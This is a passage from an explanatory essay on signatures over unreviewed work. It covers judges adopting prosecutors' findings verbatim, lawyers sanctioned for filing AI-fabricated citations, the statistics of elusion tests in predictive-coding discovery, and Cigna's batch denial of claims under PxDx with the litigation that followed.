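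Judges also rarely learn about their mistakes. They don't routinely find out whether a search turned up what the officer expected. Defendants can ask a court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but in an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, courts granted requests to exclude physical evidence in only 0.69% of them.

### Prosecutors' findings, word for word

In Texas, death row prisoners can ask a state court to consider facts that did not come out at their trial. A prisoner might argue that the defence lawyer failed to look for important evidence. The prosecution and the prisoner each propose findings of fact, and the judge is supposed to consider both before making written findings.

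In *The Problem of "Rubber-Stamping" in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, Steiker, Marcus and Posel compared judges' findings with prosecutors' drafts in 191 contested proceedings in Harris County, which includes Houston, between 1995 and 2018. In 183 of them, the judge adopted every finding the prosecutors proposed, word for word. In 167, the judge left the word "proposed" in the heading of the findings.

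A judge who had studied both sides and agreed with the prosecutors might also sign their draft to save work, since the county's trial judges have no law clerks to help them write long rulings. But the drafts often contained more than 100 findings, and 34 of the 40 judges with complete records accepted every prosecution finding in every case. The researchers could confirm live hearings in only 25 of the proceedings. In most of the others, the judge apparently chose between conflicting sworn statements without hearing the witnesses.

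Accidental mistakes in the drafts served as a rough test of whether judges had read them closely, much as planted errors would. The prosecutor's draft called Anthony Medina's second trial lawyer "Mullin" or "Mullins" instead of Millin, and the judge adopted all 254 findings without correcting the name. A judge could miss a misspelling and still think hard about the evidence. A judge in another case is harder to excuse, because she signed the prosecution's findings ten days before the prisoner had filed his own. She later withdrew her approval because the case belonged to another judge, who had by then signed an identical copy.

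Steven Butler's case is more troubling. An intellectual disability would have ruled out his execution, but a psychologist testified for the state that he did not have one. After a disciplinary case against him, the psychologist agreed to stop evaluating death row prisoners, and a higher court told the trial judge to look at the findings again. The prosecutors' new draft mostly just removed the word "credible" from references to the psychologist's evidence. The judge signed it unchanged, without asking Butler's lawyers for a draft.

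Steiker and colleagues worked at a university centre on capital punishment, and Marcus was representing Medina in federal court, so they were not neutral observers. But their main counts come from comparing court documents, which others can check. The practice also occurs outside Texas. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that Alabama courts adopted an 89-page order from the state attorney general's office one business day after receiving it, again with "proposed" in the title.

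A signed draft can decide later appeals, because the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals usually accepts the trial judge's findings and federal courts must generally defer to them. Martin Draughon was one of the few prisoners who won despite such findings. He said he had fired above a crowd while fleeing a robbery and had not meant to hit anyone. The trial judge signed prosecutors' findings that rejected his new evidence, including an expert's opinion that the fatal bullet had ricocheted. A federal court later held a hearing on the evidence and ruled that his trial lawyer had represented him inadequately.

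### Orders that cited invented cases

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two court decisions that do not exist. The wife pointed out the invented cases on appeal, and the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and sent the case back to the trial court. The appeals court suspected that the lawyer had used AI, and fined the lawyer $2,500 after finding more false citations in her brief.

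An invented case is clearer evidence of how a judge reviewed an order than a short reading time, because anyone who looks up the case will find that it doesn't exist. The judge may have read every word of the order, but evidently did not check those two citations.

Two federal judges issued rulings containing errors after their staff used AI to help prepare them. In July 2025, Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a ruling in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misdescribed decisions. The same month, Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order about a state law on diversity programmes. The original had named people not involved in the case and misquoted the law. In later letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to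 help with the draft. Both said the rulings had gone out before the usual checks were complete.

In all three cases, the losing side found the errors. Losing gave it a strong reason to check the judge's work. When a judge reviews a warrant, there is no opposing side to do this, because the person whose home the police want to search usually doesn't know about the application.

### Why courts rarely look behind an official's signature

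Neals and Wingate answered a senator's questions in writing. A court would probably not have made them testify about how they reviewed the drafts, because of a rule that grew out of a dispute over livestock fees.

In 1933 Henry Wallace, the US secretary of agriculture, set the maximum fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the order was invalid if their complaint was true. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes. Wallace had to consider the evidence before deciding, but his staff could sift and summarise it, and he did not have to attend the hearing.

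The case returned to the Supreme Court in 1938, after Wallace testified that he had dipped into the huge record and read the agents' brief. The court did not decide whether this was enough. It struck down the order because Wallace had adopted findings prepared by the officials arguing the government's case, after discussing the findings privately with them and without giving the agents a chance to respond. The Harris County judges did something similar when they signed the prosecutors' findings before the prisoner had filed his own.

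The agents' lawyers had questioned the secretary at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In the 1941 *Morgan* decision, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the questioning should never have happened. He argued that courts could not question a judge this way and that they owed the same respect to officials who make decisions like a judge's.

Officials have a duty to consider the evidence, but people who suspect they didn't can seldom question them about it. Courts presume that officials did their duty unless there is clear evidence otherwise. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court said that when officials have made formal findings, anyone who wants to question them about their reasoning must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

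There are good reasons for this presumption. Without it, the losing side could demand testimony after every decision, and staff might stop giving frank advice if they expected lawyers to ask about it later. Officials' accounts of what they were thinking months earlier would also be hard to check. A higher court can usually examine the decision itself. If an affidavit clearly establishes probable cause, a judge who skimmed it has probably done the suspect little harm.

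Under *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), a court reviewing a warrant must give great deference to the judge who found probable cause. In a borderline case, the suspect may lose because the reviewing court defers to a judgment that the first judge never really made. Even if the warrant is invalid, prosecutors can usually use the evidence if the police relied on the warrant in good faith. There is an exception for cases where the judge wholly abandoned the judicial role, but that is hard to prove without evidence about the judge's review.

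If a US government agency used AI to draft its decisions, someone who challenged one would probably have to overcome the presumption that the official who signed it had considered the evidence. Private companies do not get this presumption. Uber, for example, had to show the Amsterdam court that its staff had really reviewed the drivers' cases.

Recorded reading times weaken the case for such strong protection, since a court can check a log without making anyone testify. A 39-second approval could be a reason for the higher court to review the affidavit without deferring to the judge who signed it, even though it doesn't prove misconduct. Similarly, Steiker and colleagues propose that before federal courts defer to a state judge's findings in death penalty cases, they should consider how quickly the judge signed them, whether obvious errors remained, and whether the prisoner's own proposals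 had arrived yet.

If reading times counted in this way, some judges might leave files open for longer. Random audits of warrants, which de Figueiredo and his colleagues suggest, would be harder to get around because auditors would look for mistakes in the warrants themselves.

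## Lawyers who sign for citations and documents they have not checked

Judges and officials rarely have to explain how they reviewed what they signed, but American lawyers do. When a court filing cites a case that does not exist, the judge can order every lawyer who signed it to explain the citation, often under oath. The resulting rulings from 2025 and 2026 describe in detail who produced the AI-made parts, who read them and who checked them.

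### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign each motion or similar paper that a represented party files in a federal civil case. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and believe that the legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing it, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them. Judges ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so an honest mistake can still break the rule.

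*Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a Supreme Court opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia, placed this duty on the signer personally. Ray LeFlore had signed papers accusing the other side of forging his client's signature. The trial judge found that the accusation had no factual basis and that LeFlore had not investigated it enough. He imposed a $100,000 penalty on LeFlore's law firm, then moved half of it to LeFlore. The Supreme Court held that a judge could punish only the lawyer who signed, not the firm. According to Scalia, signers cannot leave the checking to a trusted subordinate or partner, because a lawyer who signs is stating that he "personally has applied his own judgment".

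Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented. He thought firms would supervise their lawyers better if they could be punished too. The rule changed in 1993, and a firm now normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations, but the signer still has their own duty.

In 1989, Rule 11 stated that a signature certified that the signer "has read" the paper. The committee that revised the rule in 1993 cut those words as unnecessary, because nobody could meet the other duties without reading the paper. Someone who signs under Rule 11 is therefore claiming to have reviewed the paper, while someone who clicks "I agree" is not claiming to have reviewed anything. The signer's claim may still be false, and Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what the signature means.

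### Signing unread

*Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc* (2025) was a family's federal lawsuit in Wyoming over a fire. One of their lawyers, Rudwin Ayala, drafted a request to keep certain evidence from the jury. He uploaded it to his firm's in-house AI tool with instructions such as "add more case law", and did not check the results. The filing cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. It also had the electronic signatures of Ayala's supervisor, Michael Morgan, and a local lawyer, Taly Goody, neither of whom had seen it.

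The judge held that all three lawyers had violated Rule 11. He removed Ayala from the case and fined him $3,000, and fined the other two $1,000 each. He called Morgan's trust in an experienced colleague understandable, but held that making no inquiry at all could not be reasonable.

The judge compared the signers to people who sign a contract without reading it and are still bound by it. Unlike those people, Morgan and Goody also broke a rule by failing to review what they signed. They might have caught the problem by reading it, because the invented citations had no page references and gave only a year where a legal database would have supplied the full date.

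### Reading without checking

Careful reading is not always enough. Five lawyers signed two briefs in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in Kansas. One of them, Sandeep Seth, had asked ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour, with supporting case law. He said he had meant to check the results but was caring for two dying relatives. He did not tell the others he had used AI.

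David Cooper, the local lawyer, received the briefs on the day they were due. He read both in full and understood the arguments in general terms. None of the citations seemed odd to him, so he did not look any up. Two other signers had not opened the briefs, and the fifth, a junior lawyer, had made only minor edits to Seth's work.

The judge held that all five had violated Rule 11. She fined Seth $5,000 and removed him from the case, fined the two who had read nothing $3,000 each, and gave the junior lawyer no further penalty. Reuters' *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026) reports fines of $1,000 to $5,000, so Cooper's must have been $1,000. The two who had read nothing were fined more than Cooper partly because they refused to accept responsibility.

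The judge listed eleven problems in the main brief. One involved a case that did not exist, and another gave the wrong reference for a real case. In the other nine, the brief correctly referenced real cases, but those cases did not contain the quotations or support the points it attributed to them. Cooper could have confirmed that every case existed and still missed most of the problems. To find them, he would have had to open each case and compare it with the brief.

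Software can do part of this work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free checking tools from Free Law Project, an American non-profit, and distinguishes invented cases from arguments that subtly hurt the client. A database can easily show that a case is missing, but someone still has to judge whether a real case supports the argument.

### Asking someone else to check

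Yen-Yi Anderson, a New York lawyer, had a better excuse than Morgan or Goody. She had asked a law clerk, a recent graduate, to double-check all the citations in a brief, and the clerk had assured her this was done. But the clerk had used AI for the research. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (2026), Judge Mark Kearney of Pennsylvania rejected Anderson's argument that she had taken reasonable steps. He wrote that the signing lawyer is the "final auditor" of every legal and factual claim, whoever did the research.

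Kearney imposed a monetary penalty on Anderson. He imposed none on her local co-counsel, who had signed without reading the cases but responded well when the errors were discovered. He also criticised Anderson for firing the clerk instead of training them.

Kearney's staff found eight faulty citations in this brief, while the opposing lawyers had pointed out one false quotation. The opposing lawyers may have noticed other errors and not mentioned them, but a court can't count on an opponent to find everything. Some courts now criticise lawyers who miss the other side's fabrications. The ABA Journal reports that one court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award the opposing side its legal fees, partly because that side had not alerted the court to the fabrications.

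Each signer's personal duty to check can look wasteful. If five lawyers sign a brief with 40 citations, a strict reading seems to require 200 checks, although one competent person could check all 40. Company directors, by contrast, may rely on a named auditor for the audited figures. The Wyoming court said that a lawyer who has not made a reasonable inquiry should not sign. Rule 11 requires only one signature, so most of the other lawyers could leave their names off. This would not help local lawyers such as Cooper, because the Kansas court requires a local lawyer to sign papers from visiting lawyers. The judge there saw that signature as a safeguard, but it can be one only if the local lawyer has the time and materials to check the filing. Anderson's co-counsel has since arranged to receive future filings, along with the authorities they cite, 48 hours before the deadline.

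### Three lawyers who trusted each other

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama, three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow handled two motions with invented citations. William Cranford wrote the first drafts. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford then corrected grammar and typing errors and filed the motions. He did not normally check citations that a senior colleague had added. William Lunsford, who led the group, never saw one of the motions. He skimmed the other, concentrating on the facts and headings, and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes.

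The second motion had nominally gone through a drafter, a reviser and a final reviewer. But Cranford and Lunsford both assumed that Reeves had verified his citations, so the extra approvals did almost nothing to catch errors. The firm's policy required written permission to use such AI tools for research and full checks of the results, but it had no effect on colleagues who did not know that Reeves had used one.

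The judge wrote that even a spot check would have revealed the problem. She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar authorities. She did not sanction the firm, which had been warning its lawyers about AI since 2023. She also did not sanction two other lawyers, because they had played no part in the motions that carried their names and nothing suggested that they had allowed anyone to use their signatures.

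Butler Snow argued that the penalty should be lighter because real cases supported the same legal points. The judge called that "a stroke of pure luck" and gave no credit for it. An approval isn't better evidence of review just because the unchecked part turns out to be right.

EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach* criticises the ruling and argues for more carefully graded penalties. The judge thought small fines had plainly failed to deter lawyers.

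The judge could not base the penalties on Rule 11 because both motions concerned discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence, and the rule does not apply to such motions. She found that the separate discovery rules did not cover false statements of law in these motions either. She therefore relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which required her to find conduct equivalent to bad faith. She wrote that Cranford's conduct would have been a textbook violation of Rule 11 had the rule applied.

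### Approving one version and filing another

A reviewer can find every error in a draft and still fail to keep them out of court. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a Florida appeals court ordered a lawyer to explain his filing. According to Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, the lawyer said that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version, but that the uncorrected draft had reached the court.

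If this account is accurate, the lawyer's review worked but his filing procedure failed. Hopkins recommends tying each approval to a specific version, so that any later change to the text is visible. This would reveal an old draft substituted for a reviewed one, and also the late AI changes that the European Commission's guidelines address.

The Florida Supreme Court amended a court rule on 28 May 2026, according to Rumberger's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*, so that people who sign filings represent that the legal authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". Rule 11's reasonable inquiry requirement already covers citations, but the Florida wording specifies what signers must check and leaves them less room to argue about what a reasonable inquiry involves. It is less clear whether a real case that does not support the argument counts as inaccurately cited.

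### The English ruling

The leading English decision, *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), dealt with two cases together. In the first, a barrister cited five nonexistent cases in her written legal arguments for a homeless man's claim against a London council. She denied using AI. The High Court concluded that she had either deliberately invented the citations or used AI and been untruthful about it.

The second case is closer to a bundled sign-off. In an £89 million claim against two banks, a solicitor filed material that relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The judges found it extraordinary that the lawyer had relied on his client for the accuracy of legal research, when the client should have been relying on him.

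The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even if someone else did the research. They compared this with relying on a trainee's work. They referred the lawyers in both cases to their professional regulators, and warned that courts could bring contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, involve the police. They also thought written guidance was not enough by itself, and that the leaders of firms and barristers' chambers should take practical steps to make lawyers follow it.

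### How often courts find invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal AI company Vaquill (2026). The Kansas court cites a November 2025 newspaper report that counted 509, so the total had roughly quadrupled in 11 months.

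Other counts cover smaller areas. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports more than 220 cases in US federal courts in the first three months of 2026. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by late October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases from that year with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems.

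These numbers do not show how often lawyers sign without checking. Hicks notes that most of the cases in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, involve people who represented themselves. Charlotin says he generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The database therefore leaves out invented material that nobody noticed, and it grows when judges check more closely as well as when filings get worse. The count cannot be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-made citations.

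### Signing for millions of unread documents

Lawyers also sign for reviews that are too large for anyone to check in full. In American discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a big company may have to search millions of emails. Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign the response, certifying that, after a reasonable inquiry, the lawyer believes it follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. The committee that wrote the rule explained that the lawyer certifies having made a reasonable effort to ensure the client has handed over the documents it should. If a lawyer violates the rule without substantial justification, the judge must impose a penalty.

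Since around 2012 many lawyers have met this duty with *predictive coding*, in which software sorts documents after training on examples. It typically works like this:

1. Lawyers who know the case label a set of documents as relevant or irrelevant.
2. The software learns which words and other features separate the two groups, and scores the remaining documents.
3. The lawyers check some of its choices, correct them and train it again, until further rounds change little.
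4. People usually read the high-scoring documents before handing them over, and leave the low-scoring ones unread.

Each decision to discard a document is an AI-made part, and one signature covers all of them.

An American court first approved the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case against an advertising company with about three million emails to search. The plaintiffs objected that the company's lawyer could not certify such a production as complete. Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, replied that no lawyer could honestly certify that in a case of this size, whatever the search method, and that Rule 26(g) did not require it. The rule requires lawyers to certify completeness for the basic disclosures each side makes at the start of a case, but not for responses to document requests.

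Peck also compared the software with its alternatives. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, lawyers searching documents about a train accident believed they had found at least three quarters of the relevant ones, but had found about a fifth. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared human reviewers with software-assisted ones on five search tasks. The software-assisted reviews found 77% of the relevant documents on average, against 59% for the human ones, and required people to read about 2% of the collection. Specialists call the share of relevant documents found *recall*.

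The plan Peck approved put the software through seven rounds of training and correction, followed by a check of 2,399 randomly chosen documents from the discarded pile. He also refused to let the company decide in advance to hand over only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, because nobody yet knew how many relevant ones would fall below that line.

Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck wrote that it was now settled law that courts would let a party use such software if it wanted to. He also warned against holding the software to a higher standard than keyword searches or human review, because that would discourage lawyers from using a method that might work better.

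### What a clean sample proves

The check of the discarded pile is called an *elusion test*, because it looks for relevant documents that eluded the search. Suppose a lawyer draws n discarded documents at random and finds nothing relevant. If a share p of the whole pile were relevant, the chance of such a clean sample would be

(1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. If 1% or more of the pile were relevant, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in 20, so the lawyer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The smallest sample that allows this is 299. Dividing 3 by the size of a clean sample approximates the limit, giving 1% for 300 documents and 0.1% for 3,000. The size of the pile hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If the lawyer finds one relevant document among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

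Even a rate below 1% can mean many missed documents when the pile is large. The table covers a case in which the software discarded 900,000 documents and a sample of them contained no relevant ones. The last two columns show the lowest catch rate consistent with the sample, first for a search that found 80,000 relevant documents and then for one that found 3,000.

| Clean sample | Highest likely share missed | Documents missed, at most | Lowest catch rate if 80,000 found | Lowest catch rate if 3,000 found |
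|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 27,000 | 75% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 9,000 | 90% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2,700 | 97% | 53% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 99% | 77% |

A clean sample of 300 is good evidence that the first search was thorough, but the second search could have missed three quarters of the relevant documents and still produced a clean sample. A lawyer can therefore truthfully report that more than 99% of the discarded documents are irrelevant even if the search was bad, just as a poor reviewer can have a high approval rate.

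The calculation also assumes that whoever reads the sample recognises every relevant document in it. If they recognise only 60%, they need a clean sample of about 500 to support the same claim. The lawyer also has to accept the first sample, because drawing new ones until one comes up clean proves very little.

A sample of the discarded documents cannot include any that never reached the software, such as emails the company had already excluded by keyword or messages on a phone that nobody collected. The test also gives no extra weight to important documents. If one discarded email would decide the case, a sample of 300 from 900,000 has a one in 3,000 chance of including it.

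### Document review by generative AI

Generative AI can sort documents without labelled examples. Lawyers describe in writing what counts as relevant, and the model applies the description to each document, often giving a reason. Neither of Peck's rulings involved such a model, but their reasoning does not depend on how the software works. Rule 26(g) requires a reasonable inquiry and does not specify a method.

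Judges have taken a similar approach to AI in court filings. Kearney notes that Rule 11 does not prohibit generative AI, and the Kansas court quotes a federal appeals court that saw nothing inherently wrong with using it in legal practice. Both objected to the lack of checks. A lawyer who used generative AI to sort documents should therefore be able to support the certification with an elusion test, on the same terms as a lawyer who used older software.

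The person checking a document in this test should decide whether it is relevant before seeing the model's answer, because a fluent explanation of why it is irrelevant could persuade them. The lawyers should also draw the final sample after the model has finished. If they change the instructions or switch to a new version of the model partway through, a sample drawn before the change doesn't cover the later decisions.

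### Why citations need a complete check

A lawyer might hope to approve a brief in the same way, by checking a few citations at random. This would have worked well in the Wyoming case, where eight of the nine cases were invented and checking any two would have found at least one of them. Spot checks are good at exposing a lawyer who has pasted in AI research wholesale, so the judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* was probably right about them.

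Spot checks are a poor way to show that a brief is clean. If one of 40 citations is invented, a lawyer who checks ten has a 25% chance of finding it. To reach 95%, the lawyer must check 38, and checking all 40 takes little more work. As AI systems invent fewer cases, spot checks will miss a larger share of the faulty briefs.

The law also tolerates different amounts of error in the two kinds of review. Every search of three million emails misses something, and reading them all would cost more than most lawsuits are worth, so the law requires only a reasonable effort. A brief has a few dozen citations, and a lawyer can look one up in minutes, so a lawyer who cites an invented case cannot defend it by pointing out that the others were real. In a 2024 ruling that Kearney quotes, the federal appeals court in New York held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at the very least, to read the authorities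 they rely on.

After the errors described in the Alabama ruling came to light, Butler Snow paid another firm to look for more in its lawyers' earlier filings. A team of 28 lawyers checked all of the more than 2,400 citations and found no other invented ones. Checking a random sample of 300 would have cost far less, but finding no invented citations in it would not have ruled out as many as 22 among the rest.

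## Insurance doctors who sign denials in batches

A doctor at Cigna, one of America's largest health insurers, could reject claims from dozens of unrelated patients with a single electronic signature. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* revealed the practice in March 2023. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica published the investigation jointly with The Capitol Forum. Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

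### How PxDx worked

Insurers can refuse to pay for care that is not *medically necessary*. In many states, a doctor employed by the insurer, called a medical director, must review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. Former executives told ProPublica that processing such a denial can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay for many inexpensive tests without questioning them.

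PxDx made it cheap to refuse them. According to ProPublica's account, which draws on company documents and interviews with former staff, it worked like this:

1. Cigna listed certain tests and procedures, with the diagnoses that justified each one.
2. After a patient's treatment, software compared the diagnosis on the bill with the list.
3. If they matched, Cigna paid automatically.
4. If they did not match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director.
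5. The medical director signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.

One former Cigna doctor said of signing denials, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Alan Muney, the former chief medical officer who helped develop PxDx, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

The software looks up codes in a list, so it is much simpler than the AI systems that draft briefs or reports. But the signature raises the same question of whether the person signing decided anything.

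### Where the 1.2 seconds came from

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in batches during two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Three doctors accounted for most of these denials. One rejected 121,000 claims, another more than 80,000, and the third more than 63,000.

The article attributes the average to Cigna's documents but does not show the calculation. The figure probably comes from dividing recorded time by the number of cases, since medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. It cannot be their total working time divided by the number of denials, because 121,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each take about 40 hours, or one working week out of the two months.

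Other figures in Rucker and colleagues' article differ from 1.2 seconds per denial. Fifty denials in ten seconds is 0.2 seconds each. A copy of the article on the North Dakota legislature's website preserves a counter from the web page, which showed 6,618 denials in 5,515 seconds. That is 1.2 denials per second, so someone may have inverted the ratio. Nobody could read a patient's file at any of these speeds. For comparison, the Utah judges who approved search warrants took a median of three minutes.

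An average time per claim can also make it seem that the doctor glanced at each claim in a batch for about a second, when the doctor may have looked at none of them.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to give details. Cigna (2023) later defended PxDx in a press release, and an undated fact sheet from Cigna goes further. The company makes these points:

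- PxDx speeds up payments to doctors. It matches billing codes and involves no AI or algorithm.
- It covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, that are medically necessary only for particular diagnoses.
- It applies after treatment, so it never denies anyone care.
- Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. The denials are less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.
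- Most patients pay nothing extra after a denial, because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them.
- Medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match, and will discuss them with the patient's doctor, who can appeal or resubmit the claim with an updated code.
- Medicare, the government's insurance programme for older people, and other insurers use similar processes.
- The savings go to Cigna's clients, such as employers, and medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

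In court, Cigna (2024) called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it. It quoted Muney's explanation that the system cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

Much of Cigna's account is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If 300,000 denials were the 6% of claims that Cigna did not pay automatically, about five million claims went through PxDx in those two months. But no doctor needed to see the 94% that were paid automatically. Cigna says that medical directors "review" the other 6%, but does not say what they open or how long they take. The comparison with Medicare is also in dispute, because ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject claims on medical grounds.

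A 2014 internal presentation suggests that the savings depended on not reviewing claims individually. Cigna was then paying every claim for one nerve test. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would block more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. If each denial had cost a few hundred dollars to process in the usual way, there would have been no saving.

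The right to appeal helps only those who use it, and Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. About 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would then stand without anyone looking at them again. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor had apparently considered the records and still made a poor decision, so individual review does not guarantee a good result.

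### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

In July 2023, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and others sued Cigna in a federal court in California, seeking to represent other patients. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) relied on two main duties of individual review. First, it alleged that Cigna had promised in its policies that medical necessity decisions would be made "by a Medical Director". ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, requires those who run a health plan to follow its terms. Second, section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to judge the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

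Cigna replied that it met both requirements because its doctors used PxDx to deny the claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in his March 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. He held that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He applied the same reasoning to the California law, and added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

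Judge Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that a judge at this stage asks only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible legal claim, so Drozd took their allegations as true. He also did not say how long a review must take or what a doctor must read.

Parts of the case failed. Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Kisting-Leung and two others could not sue over PxDx because they offered no evidence against a Cigna medical officer's sworn statement that every PxDx denial comes with a particular letter and that none of the three had received one.

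The other three patients had not shown that Cigna owed them money, but they could still pursue their allegation that it had broken its promise that a medical director would decide their claims. On this reasoning, an insurer can breach its duty by failing to review a claim, even if the denial was correct. A court could then order the insurer to change how it handles future claims.

Cigna (2025) has since admitted using PxDx to decide whether certain services are medically necessary, but denied the allegation about the 1.2 seconds. Another patient left the case in August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the plaintiffs submit their argument for a class action by 29 October, with the last reply due in March 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027. The two sides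 are sharing witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut, and those interviews may establish what the doctors saw before they signed.

### Rules that require a clinician's own decision

Section 1367.01(e) specifies who may deny a claim but not how they must review it, so Cigna could argue that a doctor's signature was enough. California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, makes that argument harder. Since January 2025, it has barred AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make the decision by considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law covers any software tool, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its system is not AI.

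Similar federal rules apply to Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's circumstances, and a physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it. Under guidance from 2024, insurers may use algorithms to assist with these decisions but may not substitute patterns from a larger data set for the patient's own history. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each medical necessity denial individually and use independent medical judgement.

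| Rule | What the professional must do | Would a bare signature be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan terms in *Kisting-Leung* | Decide whether care is medically necessary | No, in Drozd's reading |
| California, section 1367.01(e) | Make any decision to deny | No, in Drozd's reading |
| California, SB 1120 | Consider the recommendation, history and circumstances | No |
| Medicare Advantage | Review a denial based on the patient's circumstances | No |
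| Arizona | Review each denial and use independent judgement | No |

Compliance with all of these rules therefore depends on whether a doctor reviewed the case, but none sets a minimum time for the review. An insurer could comply on paper by having its doctors tick a box saying they had considered the patient's history. To disprove that claim, a regulator would need records of which files the doctors opened and for how long.

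State laws also generally do not cover self-funded plans, in which an employer pays the claims and hires an insurer to administer them. Federal rules require these plans to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a denial that rests on medical judgement, but not before the first denial. For these patients, a promise in the plan may be the only basis for demanding that a doctor make the first decision, so Drozd's reading of the words "by a Medical Director" matters beyond California.

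### Why a batch of decisions is not like a document

A doctor may approve a batch of 50 denials with one signature, but each of the 50 patients is entitled to a decision about their own claim. If Cigna wrongly rejects one patient's claim, it doesn't help that patient that the other 49 decisions were correct. A 30-page report may also carry one signature, but it goes to a client who wants the report as a whole to be sound.

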